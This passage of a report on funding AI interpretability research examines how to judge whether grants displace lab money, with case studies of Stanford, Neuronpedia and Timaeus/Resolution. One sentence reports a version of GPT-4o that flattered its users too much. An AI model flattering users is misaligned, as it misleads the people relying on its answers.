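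The follow-up also showed where some of the replacement money came from. The Global Fund moved money out of other malaria programmes for Sierra Leone, and PMI used savings from a fall in the price of nets for Senegal. This is direct evidence about the value of freed money, which funders otherwise have to guess.

GiveWell concluded that AMF was not primarily displacing other funders, because they would have filled the gaps quickly if it were. In 2017 GiveWell still adjusted its estimate of AMF's cost-effectiveness down by about 20 per cent, partly because other funders had covered some of the distributions.

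These cases could mislead in either direction. GiveWell warned that whatever put AMF off might have put other funders off too, in which case the distributions AMF did fund were more likely to have found another backer than the ones it didn't. But some of AMF's deals may have failed for reasons that wouldn't trouble other funders. *Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status* (Karnofsky, 2013) attributed AMF's difficulty in finding partners partly to its strong reporting requirements and its reluctance to pay for anything except nets. A project that failed because of the funder's own rules is a better guide to what would have happened to the funded projects than one the funder thought was bad.

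A foundation that funds interpretability could record why it rejected each application, then check one and two years later whether the work was done anyway. It should look for the same findings from any group, including labs, and read the acknowledgements to see who paid. It should record whether the money came from a company or another foundation, because funding from another foundation is not evidence that labs would have paid. The foundation might still miss a study that a lab did privately.

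### Comparing applicants near the funding line

A foundation could also compare applicants just above its funding line with those just below, as some studies of government R&D grants have done. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. Any jump at the line in how much company money applicants receive is probably due to the foundation's grants.

Suppose labs later fund four of the ten applicants just below the funding line but only one of the ten just above it. The grants seem to have displaced company money in 30 per cent of cases. But with groups this small, the usual margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about 60 per cent. With 100 applicants in each group and the same proportions, the range would be about 18 to 41 per cent.

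A foundation may take many years to make 100 interpretability grants near its funding cutoff, and by then the labs will have changed. Several foundations could pool their records, but the average effect might then combine debugging tools that labs want with negative results they don't. Applicants' outcomes are also not independent if most would turn to the same three or four labs for money. When one lab cancels its outside grants, ten rejected applicants can lose their alternative at once, so their outcomes may provide little more evidence than a single applicant's.

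The method also needs a real cut-off score. A programme officer who chooses projects by judgement doesn't produce scores that a researcher can compare. Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, note that researchers studying subsidies have sometimes found usable cut-offs but that this is "not the norm". Even a sound comparison applies only to applicants near the cut-off. Labs may be keener to fund the best projects, so displacement may be higher for the grants the foundation cares most about.

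A foundation could fairly compare funded and unfunded applicants by choosing at random among applications it considers equally good. It would lose little by doing this, since it has no strong preference among them. The sample would still be small, but the foundation would know that its own judgement hadn't made the groups different.

### Asking labs and grantees

The cheapest method is to ask the grantee and other possible funders. Animal Charity Evaluators asks every charity it evaluates whether it expects its funding to change, and also talks to some large donors. The evaluator acknowledges that charities may not mention a grant they hope for, or even one they are confident of getting. An interpretability group, or a lab that hopes the foundation will pay, may be just as guarded.

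An outside interviewer may get franker answers. In 2024, GiveWell gave the Center for Global Development, a research institute, $197,000 to ask why other funders weren't already paying for programmes run by GiveWell's top charities. The institute planned to interview health officials, international agencies and other foundations. GiveWell worried that people would hold back if they thought their answers would become public, so it considered combining or anonymising the answers. It also worried that its role as sponsor might bias the study.

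Specific questions make it harder to give a convenient answer. A foundation can ask the applicant for all its funding applications from the past two years, including those that failed. Before revealing that it is considering a grant, the foundation can also ask the lab which staff work on the topic and what they plan to finish this year. If the lab says it would never fund such work but has already assigned two people to it, the assignment is better evidence than the statement.

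### Reading job advertisements and publications

Labs' job advertisements are also public evidence of their plans. An advertisement for someone to build tools for tracing a model's reasoning suggests that managers have approved money for that work. Advertisements are a better guide to a lab's future work than its papers, which may describe work finished months ago. A foundation could save copies of the advertisements every month and use them to reconstruct a lab's plans later, much as GiveWell did for AMF with archived pages.

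But a job advertisement may stay online after the lab has filled the job or lost interest, and a general advertisement for "interpretability researchers" doesn't show which study the recruit will work on. A lab may also mention interpretability to attract engineers it will assign to other work.

A lab's publications are better evidence that it can do a kind of work than that it would do the next project. A lab that has published five papers on a method would plausibly fund a sixth if a philanthropic funder didn't, unless it has decided that the method doesn't work. A lack of papers is harder to interpret because labs can keep research private. Advertisements and publications are therefore most useful for finding people to ask.

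### The Treasury's deadweight and displacement

British officials who assess a job-creation scheme usually deduct deadweight and displacement from its results. Deadweight is the part that would have happened without the scheme. Displacement is the part that comes at the expense of similar activity elsewhere, as when a subsidised factory takes workers from its neighbours. The displacement rate used so far in this report is closer to what these officials call deadweight.

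Suppose a foundation pays for ten interpretability researchers. A lab would have paid for four of them anyway, so those four are deadweight. The other six positions are new, but two are filled by people who leave other interpretability groups that can't replace them, so the grant adds four researchers. If the foundation checked only whether a lab would have paid, it would count six.

*The Green Book* requires officials to always keep "business as usual" on their shortlist, meaning what they expect to happen if the proposal doesn't go ahead. In one example, a government loan keeps a company open. Its workers and premises might otherwise have gone to other firms, perhaps more productive ones, so their alternative use is a cost of the loan.

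The accuracy of these deductions depends on the evidence behind them. Officials can look at past schemes of the same kind, but foundations have little comparable experience with interpretability. Subtracting deadweight also leaves out what a lab does with the money it saves, so a foundation has to add that separately.

The correction for optimism may be a more useful practice to borrow. *The Green Book* tells officials to compare earlier forecasts with what happened and adjust new forecasts by the average error. A foundation could record its estimated displacement rate for each grant it turns down, then compare the estimates with what the follow-up finds. If it expected labs to take up a tenth of those projects and they took up a third, its estimates for new grants are probably also too low.

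### How carbon offsets passed the test

The Clean Development Mechanism, the world's largest carbon-offset scheme, let companies in industrialised countries count emission cuts in developing countries towards their own targets. A wind-farm developer could earn credits by showing that the farm needed the income from them. The developer estimated the farm's annual rate of return with and without the credits. If the return reached a benchmark only with the credits, the farm counted as additional. A national authority, an accredited auditor and the scheme's executive board then reviewed the application.

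Calel and colleagues compared wind farms in India that received carbon credits with farms that didn't. They looked for credited farms that were larger, windier and closer to the electricity grid than an uncredited farm built in the same state and year. If a developer built the worse farm without credits, the better one almost certainly didn't need them.

In 2011, for example, a 91.8-megawatt wind farm with credits opened in Jangi, Gujarat. Ten miles away, another developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm without credits, in a less windy place and farther from a substation. Of the 476 credited farms, 257 had similarly clear advantages over at least one uncredited farm. Those 257 received 52 per cent of the credits approved for Indian wind power. This is a minimum for the share that went to farms that didn't need support, since other credited farms might also have gone ahead without it. Allocating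 the credits by lottery would have given fewer to farms that clearly didn't need them.

The problem extended beyond Indian wind power. In *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, a study for the European Commission, Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016) judged that 85 per cent of the projects they covered were unlikely to deliver cuts that were both additional and correctly counted, and that only 2 per cent were highly likely to.

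The test depended on information from developers, who wanted to pass it. They knew far more about their projects than the reviewers did, and often left out the data behind their calculations. The Indian authorities also wanted projects that contributed most to national development, which favoured large farms in good locations. A foundation runs a similar test when it asks applicants to explain why nobody else will pay and then prefers the most promising applications.

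A funder could use the same comparison as Calel and colleagues. If an investor has funded a weaker start-up building the same kind of interpretability tool, the stronger start-up probably doesn't need a grant. This works less well for research, because a study's promise is harder to measure than wind speed. A lab may also refuse to fund an excellent study because the result could embarrass the lab.

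Another part of the scheme shows how a test can change behaviour. Some refrigerant factories earned credits for destroying a potent greenhouse gas that they produced as a by-product. Calel and colleagues recount that Chinese and Russian factories ran overtime to make more of the gas because the credits were worth much more than the refrigerant. Similarly, if a foundation funds only projects that labs have refused to fund, a lab can refuse a project so that the foundation will pay for it.

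### Grant terms that make a difference

Payments tied to milestones let a foundation respond to new information. Suppose it splits a $1 million grant into two equal payments, and there is a 30 per cent chance that a lab will publish the same work before the second is due. If the foundation cancels the second payment when that happens, it saves $150,000 on average. At each milestone, it must check what labs are doing as well as whether the grantee has delivered its report. If the foundation pays only for positive results, researchers may avoid risky questions that labs were unlikely to fund.

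A funding guarantee goes further, because the foundation pays only if another funder doesn't. In 2025, when US government support for malaria medicine campaigns became uncertain, GiveWell considered helping in 11 countries and provided guarantees in six. These covered preparations in case American money didn't return, so local organisations could start on time. A foundation could similarly guarantee a research group's salaries while a lab decides whether to renew its contract. But if the lab knows about the guarantee, it has less reason to renew.

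Company co-funding can show that a lab values a project, but it doesn't show that the foundation's share is additional, because the lab might have been willing to pay for the whole project. The lab can also count money it already planned to give toward its contribution. The foundation could require the contribution to come on top of what the lab spent on outside interpretability the year before. The lab might still cut its internal budget, so the condition works best when the lab will share figures for both outside and internal spending.

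A grant whose results are published openly keeps some of its value even when a lab would have done the same research privately, but publication can also free up money at several labs at once. The grant agreement should require publication of code and negative results, set a deadline, and give no company the right to block release.

Independence from labs matters most when the grant pays for a test of their claims. The foundation can require that the tested lab has no veto over the report and doesn't pay the researchers. The researchers may still need the lab's permission to examine its model, so they should agree on access before the test starts and say in the report if the lab withdraws it. The foundation can also promise money for the following year, so that the researchers don't have to soften their findings to win a contract from the lab.

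### Are strict tests worth the cost?

Checking whether a grant is additional takes staff time, delays projects and sometimes leads a foundation to reject good ones. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on the size of the grant and on whether the result could change the decision.

Suppose a foundation thinks the displacement rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Assume also that there is no delay and that freed money does neither good nor harm. The grant is then worth 50 cents per dollar on average. If the next best grant is worth 60 cents, the foundation should decline. Now suppose a check identifies the correct rate three times out of four. If the check indicates 0.2, the grant is worth 65 cents on average, so the foundation gains 5 cents per dollar by making it instead of the next best grant. The check gives that result half the time, so the average gain is 2.5 cents per dollar.

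That amounts to $5,000 for a $200,000 grant and $50,000 for a $2 million one. If the check costs $15,000, and that money would have done $9,000 worth of good elsewhere, the check is worthwhile only for the larger grant. If the next best grant were worth only 30 cents, the check would be useless at any grant size, because the grant would still be worth 35 cents after an unfavourable result and the foundation should make it anyway.

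The same check would reject a quarter of the grants with low displacement. If the next best grant is worth 60 cents per dollar, each such mistake loses 20 cents per dollar, while avoiding a grant with high displacement saves 40 cents. The strict check therefore does more good than harm in this example, but a foundation with poor alternatives should be more willing to fund a grant that might have high displacement.

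A funder can avoid many of these costs by using simple rules. Cames and colleagues recommended limiting carbon credits to project types that were very likely to be additional, instead of relying on tests of each project. A foundation could likewise approve independent tests of labs' claims after a short check, and investigate only commercial tools and start-ups in detail. *The Green Book* also tells officials to match the effort to a proposal's scale, cost, complexity and risk.

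Demanding terms can also deter good partners. In 2013, GiveWell stopped recommending the Against Malaria Foundation, its top-rated charity, because the foundation was struggling to complete large deals, partly due to its own requirements. For a small grant to a university group, a publication agreement and one conversation with the lab most likely to fund the work instead may be enough.

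## Which real interpretability grants look additional?

The three cases below apply these methods to ordinary public records: a gift to a university group, two small grants for free research tools, and a series of grants to a research start-up that ended in a $160 million award. Each case includes a range for the displacement rate. The ranges are illustrative judgements, since nobody has measured the rates, and they count only company money. Other foundations or governments that might have paid are noted separately.

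### Christopher Potts's research at Stanford

In April 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended a $743,500 gift to Stanford University for interpretability research led by Christopher Potts. Good Ventures confirms the amount and purpose on its website. The month comes from Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research* (2026), which matched its entry to the funder's data. The public description names no projects, but the essay Potts wrote that August suggests what the money might support.

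Potts urged the field to do more deep theory, study behaviour that people care about, find more ways to improve models, and "diversify away from AI safety". Companies would probably leave most of the theory to others, but they would pay for better models. Potts thinks interpretability has already led to some better models. In 2013, for example, two researchers developed a way to see what an image classifier was responding to, and used it to find a better classifier. The more the Stanford work resembles this example, the more likely it is that a company would have paid for it.

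In April 2025, no company scheme was an obvious source of $743,500 for this research. OpenAI had disbanded the team behind its Superalignment Fast Grants a year earlier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropists had set up in late 2023. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund had just over $10 million and chose one group of projects from more than 100 proposals. Its awards included one to the University of Illinois to test the hacking risks of AI agents and one to the University of Toronto to study how groups of language models behave. The Stanford gift would have used about 7 per cent of the fund.

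A lab could also have paid Stanford directly. Anthropic and Goodfire were interested enough in academic work to organise the meeting for which Potts wrote the essay, but inviting a professor costs much less than funding a research group.

Another foundation was a more likely alternative funder. Stanford might have found similar money about a year later through Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call for interpretability proposals. Open Philanthropy also gave $737,000 over two years to a group led by Atticus Geiger, who commented on a draft of Potts's essay, for research, free course materials and a mentorship programme. When a foundation regularly supports neighbouring groups like these, other funders may leave the subject to it, as GiveWell suspects has happened with malaria medicine.

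Labs gain published methods from this kind of research, and they can hire the students who worked on it. They may also learn that a method they like doesn't work. Stanford's natural-language group produced AxBench, a test of ways to steer language models. AxBench found that "even simple baselines" do better than sparse autoencoders, which several labs have worked on extensively. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that breaks a model's internal signals into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. AxBench was public before the April gift, so the gift didn't pay for it. It shows that Stanford researchers publish results a lab might prefer not to, and that they could do some of this work without the new money.

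An illustrative displacement rate for the gift is 0 to 0.25, so it looks mostly additional to company spending, although perhaps less so to other foundations' spending. At 0.25, the gift would be harmful only if the freed company money did more than three times as much harm per dollar as the research does good.

Being additional doesn't make the Stanford gift a good safety grant. Open Philanthropy made it as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, but Potts thinks interpretability has not come close to making AI safer so far. He gives the example of a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users too much. People noticed the problem by watching how the model behaved and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part. If only half of the Stanford research helps with safety, a funder that cares only about safety gets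 50 cents of value per dollar, even if the gift displaces no other money.

A list of the group's funding applications from 2024 and 2025 could easily overturn this estimate. For instance, if a lab had already offered $400,000 for the same work, the displacement rate would be 0.54.

### Neuronpedia and SAE Lens

Neuronpedia is a free website where researchers can look up the features inside a language model, see which texts activate them, and test the effect of turning them up or down. SAE Lens is a free software library for training and studying sparse autoencoders. Both received early support from Manifund, a platform that gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who choose what to fund. In July 2023, regrantors gave $2,500 to Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who created Neuronpedia, and $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who went on to write SAE Lens.

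Manifund describes these as two of its best grants in a post that asks donors to fund its 2026 programme, so it had a reason to choose flattering examples and to take credit for what followed. It asked the AI model Claude to rank its past grants with hindsight, then used Claude's first five choices and its eighth. Such a list can show that some small grants preceded large successes, but not how often small grants succeed.

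Lin had already built a working version of the site when the regrantor Austin Chen paid the $2,500 for it. Chen guessed that the three or four weeks of engineering would normally have cost $10,000 to $20,000, according to Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. A retroactive grant can't cause the work it rewards, so its additionality depends on whether it encouraged Lin to continue.

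The project Lin continued was also very different from today's site. Neuronpedia began as a game in which players guessed what parts of a small language model did. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, recalls that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game served only one narrow research question, and in early 2024 Lin took Bloom's advice and dropped it to build tools for researchers. Bloom's $25,000 grant may therefore have mattered more to Neuronpedia than Lin's $2,500 grant. It paid for six months of research by Bloom, who had already worked independently for six months.

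Lin was the most likely alternative funder in 2023. Another funder approved $25,000 soon after the Manifund grant, but by February 2024 the money had run out and Lin was paying for the site personally while working more than 70 hours a week. Lin had also offered to sell equity, but doubted that "an AI safety game will beat the S&P 500". Without grants, the project would probably have continued until Lin ran out of savings or patience.

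A company did pay for part of the next stage. In February 2024, Lin was looking for $250,000 a year and applied to both OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the philanthropic Long-Term Future Fund. The fund paid for a year, and OpenAI also gave Neuronpedia money through its scheme. This is better evidence of company interest than anything in the Stanford case. OpenAI may have given Neuronpedia less because of the fund's grant, but any money it saved probably went to another applicant.

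### Would labs have built these tools themselves?

Labs gained a lot from Neuronpedia. Google DeepMind uses it to publish Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma models. In May 2025, Anthropic released a free version of its method for tracing the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), two people on its fellowship programme wrote the software library, and Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, connected it to the website. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reports that users generated almost 5,000 diagrams of a model's reasoning within about two weeks. The site received as many as 100,000 automated requests a day and didn't charge researchers who needed a higher request limit.

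Gemma Scope provides the clearest sign of possible displacement. Decode Research had completed about a fifth of the work of generating 40 million pages of data about Gemma Scope's features when it asked Manifund's funders for money to continue. According to Manifund, Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. So a manager at one of the world's richest companies encouraged a project that published the company's research to seek charitable money.

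This doesn't prove that Google would otherwise have paid. A research manager may find it much easier to recommend a grant than to get a large company to approve a payment to a tiny outside group. It's also unclear who paid in the end. Manifund's *Neel Nanda* lists $6,800 for SAE Lens and other Decode projects and $13,000 for TransformerLens, another free interpretability library, but nothing specifically for the Gemma Scope data, so Google may have covered the cost.

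Labs would almost certainly have built some kind of viewer for their own researchers, who can't study millions of features without one. Neuronpedia began with data and code that OpenAI released. But a lab has little reason to maintain a public site that also displays its competitors' work. Neuronpedia (2026) hosts releases from university groups and from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and Goodfire. Researchers at Goodfire and the non-profit EleutherAI have uploaded their own diagrams in a format based on Anthropic's, so anyone can explore them with the same tools.

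The labs' combined savings could still be large. Suppose that without Neuronpedia, three labs would each have spent $50,000 a year putting their own releases online. The site would then save them $150,000 a year, or 60 per cent of the $250,000 a year that Lin was looking for. But the public would get one shared site instead of three separate ones, and the shared site may be worth considerably more.

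These illustrative rates differ by what the money buys.

| Use of the money | Illustrative displacement rate |
|---|---|
| The first grants, in 2023 | 0 to 0.1, possibly below 0 |
| Running a shared public site | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Publishing one lab's research on the site | 0.4 to 0.9 |

The first rate is low because OpenAI didn't announce its scheme until five months after the grants, and no other company seems to have been interested. It could be negative because the early money may have kept the project going until companies were willing to help. If the $27,500 led companies to spend $10,000 they wouldn't otherwise have spent, the rate would be about −0.36. The last rate is high because the lab has the money, the staff and most of the motive. A foundation that is asked to pay for publishing a lab's research should first ask the lab to pay.

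With AI coding tools, building an interpretability tool is now often "a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt", according to Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. A lab is therefore more likely to build its own tool if nobody else does, but it saves very little when someone does. If a foundation spends $100,000 on a tool that a lab would otherwise have built for $500, the grant saves the lab only $500. The displacement rate is then 0.005, even though the grant has added almost nothing. Computing time, upkeep and checking other people's contributions still cost money, so grants for these are easier to justify.

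Neuronpedia now lists Anthropic as a supporter, alongside Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund. The most useful thing for a new funder to know would be how much Anthropic gives and for what. If Anthropic pays the full cost of hosting its own releases, a foundation's money mostly helps everyone else, but if it gives only a token amount, the foundation is probably covering part of that cost.

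### From Timaeus to Resolution

Timaeus began as a six-month project on developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's internal structure forms during training. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) describes Timaeus's aim as understanding how a model's training data and design determine its behaviour in new situations. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution. The table follows Manifund (2026).

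| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Manifund regrantors | $143,000 |
| Late 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $455,000 |
| 2024 | Manifund regrantors, Survival and Flourishing Fund | Not stated |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $2 million and $1.5 million |
| 2026, to Resolution | Coefficient Giving | $160 million |

Good Ventures records two grants in January 2025 that total $1,557,000, which together are probably the $1.5 million in Manifund's account.

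No company appears in the table. Timaeus was doing theoretical research without an obvious product, and a lab that liked the idea could have hired its founders instead of funding it. An illustrative displacement rate for the 2023 money is therefore 0 to 0.05. Another foundation was much more likely than a company to have paid, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave three times as much a few months later. Manifund says its regrantors' published reasons for supporting Timaeus helped as evidence in applications to larger funders, so the first grant may also have made the second more likely.

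Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, said that Manifund's money let the team "start months earlier". Suppose there was a 70 per cent chance that another foundation would have funded the project a few months later, and that the delay would have reduced the project's value by a tenth. Suppose also that the other foundation spent its freed money on something 60 per cent as good. Each dollar from Manifund was then worth 79 cents, with 37 cents coming from the project and 42 cents from whatever the other foundation funded instead. The early grant was a good one on these assumptions, but more than half its value came from projects that Manifund didn't choose.

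Manifund's own estimate is much more favourable. It credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, which is 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At that rate, the $143,000 would have returned $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund's regrantors have given away altogether. The 20 per cent is a guess that Manifund considers conservative. If the right share were below about 14 per cent, the grant's return would be less than the $5.2 million.

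A more basic flaw is that the measure treats money raised as the benefit. Coefficient Giving could have spent the $160 million on other safety work, so the money is a cost to weigh against the value of the research. Investors in a start-up can sell their shares when its value rises, but someone who funded Timaeus in 2023 has only helped to create an organisation that now costs much more to run.

Manifund also argues that starting a safety project three months earlier is very valuable, because in one forecast the leading AI company is only three months ahead when AI research becomes fully automated. That holds only if the head start lasts until then. A project that begins three months early in 2023 may lose the advantage to a single hiring delay.

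A commenter on Manifund's post suggested a way to make better use of displacement between foundations. A small, fast funder would give a project $50,000. If a large foundation later gave the project $500,000, the project would use part of that money to repay the small funder, which could then support something else. This would give the small funder a reason to look for projects that the large foundation is likely to support. The commenter recalled reading that people who choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund are instead less keen on a project when they expect Coefficient Giving to fund it.

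### Does Resolution's pay draw researchers away from labs?

Resolution's work is much broader than interpretability. It wants to find alignment methods that deserve more confidence, or evidence of why alignment is hard, by combining theory, experiments and AI systems that can do part of the reasoning. Resolution says $108 million of the grant is the base and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. It plans to use a small part of the base to fund other alignment researchers and shared tools it relies on.

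A lab is very unlikely to have given $160 million to Resolution, an independent organisation that wants to put its research on a more equal footing with the labs'. Other philanthropists were a more realistic alternative to Coefficient Giving. Resolution hopes that the OpenAI Foundation and newly rich Anthropic shareholders will fund similar work, but Coefficient Giving decided within six weeks and is the only funder so far. Waiting for the others might have saved Coefficient Giving some money, but it might also have delayed the research by a year or more.

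Company money could still be involved, because labs employ many of the people Resolution might want to hire. Resolution pays well above the norm for non-profits and universities, but doesn't match the shares that labs offer. A researcher who cares only about money will therefore stay at a lab, but one who would prefer to work independently no longer has to take such a large pay cut.

Resolution may draw even more people from universities, smaller non-profits and government, since it can offer most of them a raise. Manifund estimates that about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute, where Bloom now leads the work on model transparency. The founders from the institute already worked for a public body, so the grant has displaced some government research unless the institute replaces them. A university group like Potts's may have to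 pay more to keep its researchers, even though it also gets money from Coefficient Giving.

Suppose Resolution hires 50 researchers, and their old employers fill some of the vacancies with people who are new to safety research. The table covers this case, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Previous job | Researchers hired | Safety jobs left unfilled | Safety researchers added |
|---|---|---|---|
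| Safety team at a lab | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Safety research elsewhere | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Capabilities team at a lab | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Work outside the field | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 15 | 35 |

The field gains 35 safety researchers. The labs save the salaries of five, so if everyone costs the same, the displacement rate is 0.1. A graduate who chooses Resolution over a lab's safety team has the same effect as someone who leaves the lab, if the lab doesn't hire anyone else. A plausible illustrative range for the whole grant's displacement rate is 0.05 to 0.3, and the upper end is more likely if Resolution recruits mainly from labs' safety teams.

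Hiring from labs can be a drawback or the purpose of the grant, depending on what the researchers were doing there. A funder who worries about capabilities work should welcome the five who leave it, because labs may take a long time to replace experienced people. For the ten who leave safety teams, the funder has to compare the work they would do at Resolution with the work they would have done at the labs. A researcher at Resolution can publish a result that would embarrass a lab, but may lose access to the internals of the best closed models.

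Suppose a safety researcher does 1.5 times as much good at Resolution as at a lab, and the lab has a 50 per cent chance of finding an equally good replacement from outside the field. The lab's expected loss is then half a researcher, so the move adds the equivalent of one lab safety researcher. If instead the work is equally valuable in both places and the lab leaves the job empty, the move adds nothing, and Coefficient Giving pays a salary that the lab would otherwise have paid.

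The condition on the last $52 million doesn't distinguish between these cases if "hiring success" only means filling jobs. Before paying, Coefficient Giving could ask where each recruit came from and give more weight to recruits from capabilities teams or outside the field than to those from other safety groups.

A record of the first 50 recruits' previous jobs, and what had happened to those jobs a year later, would narrow the range more than any other evidence. The displacement rate could be well above 0.3 if most recruits came from labs' safety teams and the labs left the vacancies open, but it would be close to zero if most came from physics or mathematics departments.
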